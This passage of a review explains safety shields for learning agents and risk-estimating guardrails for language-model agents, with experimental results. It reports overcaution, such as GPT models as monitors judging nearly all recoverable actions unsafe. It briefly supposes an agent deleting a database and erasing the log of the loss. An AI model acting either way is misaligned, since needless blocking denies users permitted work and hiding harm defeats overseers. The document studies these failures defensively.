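Here $\phi$ is the list of features and $\hat\theta$ contains the weights estimated from the data. The term $\sigma$ is large where the data contain few similar features, and $\beta$ sets how much to subtract for this uncertainty.

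1. The designer supplies a small initial safe set and a list of safe actions for each state in it.
2. The agent learns inside this set and the program records its steps.
3. The program starts from the whole region that the designer considers safe. It removes the states whose cautious estimate is below $1-\epsilon$, and repeats this with the smaller set until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining states form a proposed new safe set.
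4. The program collects fresh data from independent runs and checks the proposed set against them. The set replaces the old one only if every state passes.

Step 4 uses independent data so that the agent doesn't mistake lucky results for safety. Suppose a robot crosses each of 100 ledges 10 times, with a 10% risk of falling on each crossing. It will have no falls on about 35 of them. If it picks those 35 and judges them by the same crossings, they will look completely safe, but on new crossings it would still fall about 10% of the time.

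Hashimoto and colleagues included an optional rule that accepts a new set only if it contains the old one, so that random errors in the estimates cannot shrink the set. This counteracts the hot stove effect, but it also keeps a dangerous state in the set even if later data correctly identify the danger.

They tested the method on a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The car had to keep its position and speed within fixed limits. The table shows how many of 30 training runs had no violations and how many reached the goal at least once.

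| Learning algorithm | No violations: unshielded | No violations: shielded | Reached goal: unshielded | Reached goal: shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| SARSA | 9 | 30 | 23 | 20 |

The safety improvement is large. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that SARSA reached the goal less often because the shield restricted the fast movements the car needed near the edge of the safe set. But a difference of three runs in 30 could easily be chance, and the DQN agents reached the goal more often with a similar shield. The guarantee depends on the linear assumption, which Hashimoto and colleagues describe as a practical compromise, and it covers each certified set separately, not a whole series of updates.

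### How much risk each method accepts in order to learn

| Method | Risk while collecting data | Risk permitted by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding | Every action in every state, in a simulator or from existing records | The designer's limit for the whole run, with 95% confidence in the experiments |
| Adaptive shielding | A random action on 5% of steps, even if the shield forbids it | By default up to 5% over the next 100 steps, judged afresh in each state, or more if no action qualifies |
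| Growing and certifying | Up to $\epsilon$ per step inside the initial safe set | Up to $\epsilon$ of leaving the set within $N$ steps, at a confidence level the designer chooses |

These limits are not directly comparable. The learning procedure of Hashimoto and colleagues uses $N = 1$, so $\epsilon$ is a risk per step. Neither this limit nor the adaptive shield's 5% caps the total risk, because both apply to single actions. Only the robust shield limits the risk of the whole run, but it requires existing samples of the dangerous actions. A robot without a good simulator or old records would have to collect those samples by taking the risks the shield is meant to prevent.

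### Simulated fear that varies with uncertainty

An agent can also be cautious at first and relax as its surroundings become more predictable. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan and colleagues) models this with two learning systems. An instrumental system learns the value of actions from both rewards and punishments, as Q-learning does. A Pavlovian fear system learns only how much punishment to expect in each state, and a higher expectation makes the agent more inclined to withdraw. A weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly fear influences the final choice.

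In the flexible version, $\omega$ depends on how wrong the agent's recent predictions have been. The program keeps a running average $\Omega$ of the size of the prediction errors and sets

$$\omega = \min(\kappa\,\Omega,\; 1),$$

where $\kappa$ is a scaling factor. With $\kappa = 2$, an average error of 0.3 gives a fear weight of 0.6, and an average error of 0.05 gives 0.1.

In the main simulation, the agent crossed a grid to a goal worth 1 and lost 0.1 in each painful cell. On 10% of moves, it went sideways instead of in the intended direction. Over 1,000 episodes, a fixed fear weight of 0.5 reduced total pain, but the agent took more steps to reach the goal. At 0.9, the agent did poorly on both measures because it could lose track of the goal. The flexible agent suffered almost as little pain as the agent with a weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its fear weight settled at 0.42 instead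 of zero because the random sideways moves kept causing prediction errors.

Two other mazes showed how a constant fear bias can prevent learning. One had a small reward on one side and, on the other, a larger reward behind a painful patch. As the fixed fear weight increased, the agent learned less about the value of the path to the larger reward, as in the hot stove effect. In the other maze, which had three routes, raising the weight to 0.7 reduced pain, but raising it further could increase both the pain and the number of steps.

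This comparison somewhat favours the flexible agent, because Mahajan and colleagues tuned two of its parameters for each maze but included only three fixed fear weights in the main comparison. They claim only that some settings of the flexible method ease the conflict between safety and efficiency. They also acknowledge that a single learning system with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly.

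The flexible method may not help an agent that has stopped visiting a place. The program updates the average error separately for each state, so the error for an unvisited state stays the same and the agent's fear of it does not fade. In the simulations, sideways moves and random choices could still take the agent to places it would otherwise have avoided.

### Evidence from people in virtual reality

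In a separate experiment, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether people's fear bias varies with uncertainty. In virtual reality, 28 participants touched or withdrew from jellyfish of four colours and sometimes received a mild electric shock. For two colours, the correct response avoided a shock 80% of the time. For the other two, the chance of a shock in the first half of the 240 trials was 50% whatever the participant did. After that, the correct response became 80% effective.

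Participants received 89 shocks on average, fewer than the 120 expected by chance, so they learned the task. But the direct measures of withdrawal bias showed no statistically significant effect. Mahajan and colleagues explain that these measures were noisy and could not distinguish withdrawal caused by fear from random exploration.

The evidence for flexible fear is that a model with a flexible fear weight predicted participants' choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed weight. Adding a general bias towards one of the two responses improved the fit further. For most participants, that bias was towards touching the jellyfish.

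Uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so a fear bias that fades with time might fit the data just as well. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would also include colours whose outcomes became less predictable. The experiment also did not test whether flexible fear makes people safer or more efficient, so only the simulations support that advantage.

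## Risk estimates as guardrails for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, chooses the actions. It may write commands to browse websites, edit files, buy goods or steer a vehicle. A guardrail is a component that checks the agent's commands or replies as it runs, much as a shield does. It is harder to design than a shield for a robot on a ledge because nobody can list everything the agent might write, and no compact model describes the effects of each command. Failure is also hard to define, since "do not harm the user" has no clear boundary from which to measure distance.

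Many guardrails only classify the text of a request or reply as safe or unsafe, and block it if it looks unsafe. They can miss harm that builds up over several steps that each look harmless, such as a series of small purchases that empties a bank account. Other guardrails therefore estimate whether an action will lead to a failure later.

### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail based on a set of theories about how the world works. They assume that one theory is true but that nobody knows which. Each theory has a posterior probability, which is its plausibility given the data so far, and its own estimate of how likely an action is to cause harm. The guardrail uses the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible, because an average can hide a serious danger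 that only an unlikely theory predicts.

It ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps the $n$-th one if

$$P(n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(m \mid D),$$

where $D$ is the data and a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more theories. It rejects an action if any of these theories puts the probability of harm above a threshold $C$. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's probability before any data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest estimate never falls below the true probability of harm.

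Suppose there are three theories about the ledge and no data yet.

| Chance of a slip per step | Plausibility | Risk of a crossing | Largest $\alpha$ that keeps the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | 2.0% | 1 |
| 1% | 30% | 3.9% | 0.33 |
| 5% | 10% | 18.5% | 0.10 |

The average risk is 4.2%, so a guardrail that used it would allow the crossing under a 5% limit. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the cautious guardrail drops the third theory and also allows the crossing. But for 95% confidence whichever theory is true, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. The guardrail then uses a risk of 18.5% and blocks the crossing. Ruling out the third theory would take 70 ledge steps without a slip, which the robot never takes if it stays inland.

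Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten options has some of ten known features. An option's reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, plus random noise. If a reward exceeds a fixed level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the options with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 choices, and it ends early if the guardrail rejects every option.

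The experiment covered 10,000 episodes. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Less intervention increased the agent's reward up to a point, but with a threshold of 10%, early explosions began to reduce it. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ did about as well as averaging the theories. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at first, so 95% confidence in the guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, presumably well within the range where the agent can do almost nothing.

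As with other limits on single actions, the risks add up. At 10% per choice, the chance of an explosion within 25 choices is 93%. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at this setting.

Checking several theories can discourage tampering. Suppose a software agent could delete a database and then erase the log entry that records the loss. One theory defines harm as losing the database, and another defines it as a log entry reporting a loss. As long as the log is accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so a guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both. It then rejects the deletion because the first theory predicts harm.

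Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among the open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. A possible remedy is to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. Calculating the posterior probabilities for a realistic set of theories is also very difficult, and an agent might learn to exploit errors in an approximation.

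The later theoretical paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that withholds an answer if giving it, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. A threshold of 0.69 lets the odds double, so the probability of harm can rise from 1% to about 2%, or from 10% to about 18%. Like the ratio shield of Jansen and colleagues, this rule is strictest where the alternative is safest. The paper specifies what the training data must look like but gives no finished algorithm for preparing them. Its safety argument also does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

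### Counting what the agent usually does

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, uses a single small model built from records of the agent's behaviour. An engineer first writes yes-or-no questions about the safety rule. If the rule is that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The three answers together define the state, so there are at most eight states.

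1. The program records the agent performing tasks and converts each moment into a state.
2. It counts the moves between states. In one example, the stove went from off to on in 31 of 184 moves, or 16.8%. The program also adds one to the count for every move that is physically possible, so that moves it has not yet observed do not get a probability of zero.
3. For each state, it calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.
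4. While the agent runs, the program looks up this probability and intervenes if it is below a threshold $\theta$. It either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt, the text that the language model reads before choosing an action. The agent can ignore the warning.

The extra counts make the estimate more cautious when data are scarce. If the agent has left a state 30 times without ever moving to the unsafe one of three possible next states, the program still gives that move a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. Like a safety critic's score, the estimate assumes that the agent will continue to behave as it did in the records.

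Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. They built ProbGuard's model from 30 recorded runs per task.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.6% | 10.4% |
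| Warn, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented 94% of unsafe runs but also 82% of completions. Without a guardrail, the shares of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, which suggests that every run counted as one or the other. If so, stopping at $\theta = 0.5$ ended 37.5% of runs, and nearly half of these would have finished safely. Stopping the same share of runs at random would have left 25.4% unsafe and 37.1% completed. The risk estimate was therefore only slightly better than chance at selecting runs to stop. The warnings worked much better, preventing about two-thirds of unsafe runs and keeping four-fifths of completions, because the agent could change its plan and continue.

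Thirty runs are too few to estimate the probabilities accurately. Wang and colleagues calculate that keeping the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs on the household tasks.

ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, self-driving software that does not use a language model. At $\theta = 0.3$, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning before a violation. At $\theta = 0.5$, the false-alarm rate was 75%. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at $\theta = 0.7$, but it is of little practical use because the false-alarm rate at that setting was 100%.

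### Steering the agent to a safe alternative

Stopping can be unsafe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car already heading for an obstacle. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

ReGuard is a small language model that reads a text description of the situation and learns a safety value like the one in reachability analysis. This value is the smallest future safety margin if the agent acts as safely as possible from now on. The margin measures outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the budget minus the total in a shopping cart. If a proposed action's value is zero or less, ReGuard replaces the action with the one that has the highest value.

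Suppose a cart contains six items at \$20 and four at \$5, the budget is \$50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout. Removing five of the \$20 items would leave \$40, a margin of \$10. If the agent removes a \$5 item first, the lowest total it can still reach is \$55. If only the margin at checkout counts, that first removal has a value of −5 and ReGuard would block it, even though it lowers the total.

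A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Pandya and colleagues treat each token as an action but update the margin only when the whole command is complete. During training, they allow only tokens that the original model considers likely, since optimising for safety alone could produce gibberish. When ReGuard has to write full sentences, it chooses tokens with probability

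$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q_{\text{base}}(a) + \beta\, Q_{\text{safe}}(a)}{T}\right),$$

where $Q_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's score for a token, $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is its safety value and $T$ controls randomness. They set $\beta$ to 38 because the original scores were around 20 to 30 while the safety values were around 0.5 to 1.

In the main test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles, and the model chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows the results when each guardrail steered the car itself. The last column shows how often each guardrail classified an action as unsafe when the best recovery policy could still have prevented a failure.

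| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed | Recoverable actions judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% | 0% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% | 100% |

The two GPT models were therefore far too cautious as monitors, yet they still drove poorly. ReGuard was not cautious enough. It identified only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery attempt would fail, because it overestimated its ability to recover.

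Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect other language models. They compared it with a version of the text classifier LlamaGuard that they had trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger. The cars it protected reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones. Adding a separate recovery policy helped little, since a warning one step before a crash often came too late.

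In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, also a language model, and intervened on 62% of steps. The success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that did the opposite of any advice unless it sounded urgent, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Unlike in the steering test, ReGuard's prompt included the correct action, so it only had to persuade the driver.

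In the shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within a \$50 budget, compared with five for the same small model without safety training. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget, without extra training. The score did not measure whether the buyer got the most useful items, so it could not be used to detect excessive caution. ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably signals failures, which many software tasks lack, and it has no formal guarantee.

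### Asking a language model to predict the consequences

A language model can also make the prediction itself, without a simulator or a hand-written list of states. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. It improved safety with models of various sizes, but open models without extra training often rated reasonable exploration as highly risky. *DreamGuard* (2026) proposes a more efficient predictor than a language model that reasons about the future before every action.

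*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested general versions of this design with four language models. In one version, the agent could consult a prediction but could also ignore it. In the other, a guardrail checked the predicted consequences of each eligible action and returned risky actions for revision. The table compares agents that had no predictions with agents whose actions the guardrail could block. The office scores run from 0 to 100, and a safe success is a household task completed with confirmed safety.

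| Model | Office tasks: safety | Office tasks: completion | Household tasks: safe success | Household tasks: any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% | 77.6% → 77.6% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% | 96.2% → 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% | 98.7% → 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% | 97.5% → 94.0% |

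Blocking improved safety for every model on the office tasks, though two of them completed noticeably less work. On the household tasks, only Gemini completed more tasks safely. With the guardrail, the models also processed 6.3 times as much text on office tasks and 3.2 times as much on household tasks. Optional predictions were even less useful. On the office tasks, they usually led the agent to change its action, but at most a fifth of the cases Zhao and colleagues checked became safer.

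Part of the problem is that the predictions missed many risks, especially those several steps ahead. Overall accuracy can hide this, because a model that calls every action safe is 95% accurate if only 5% of actions are risky. But some of the safety gains persisted when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from making the agent reconsider an action, whether or not the warning is correct.
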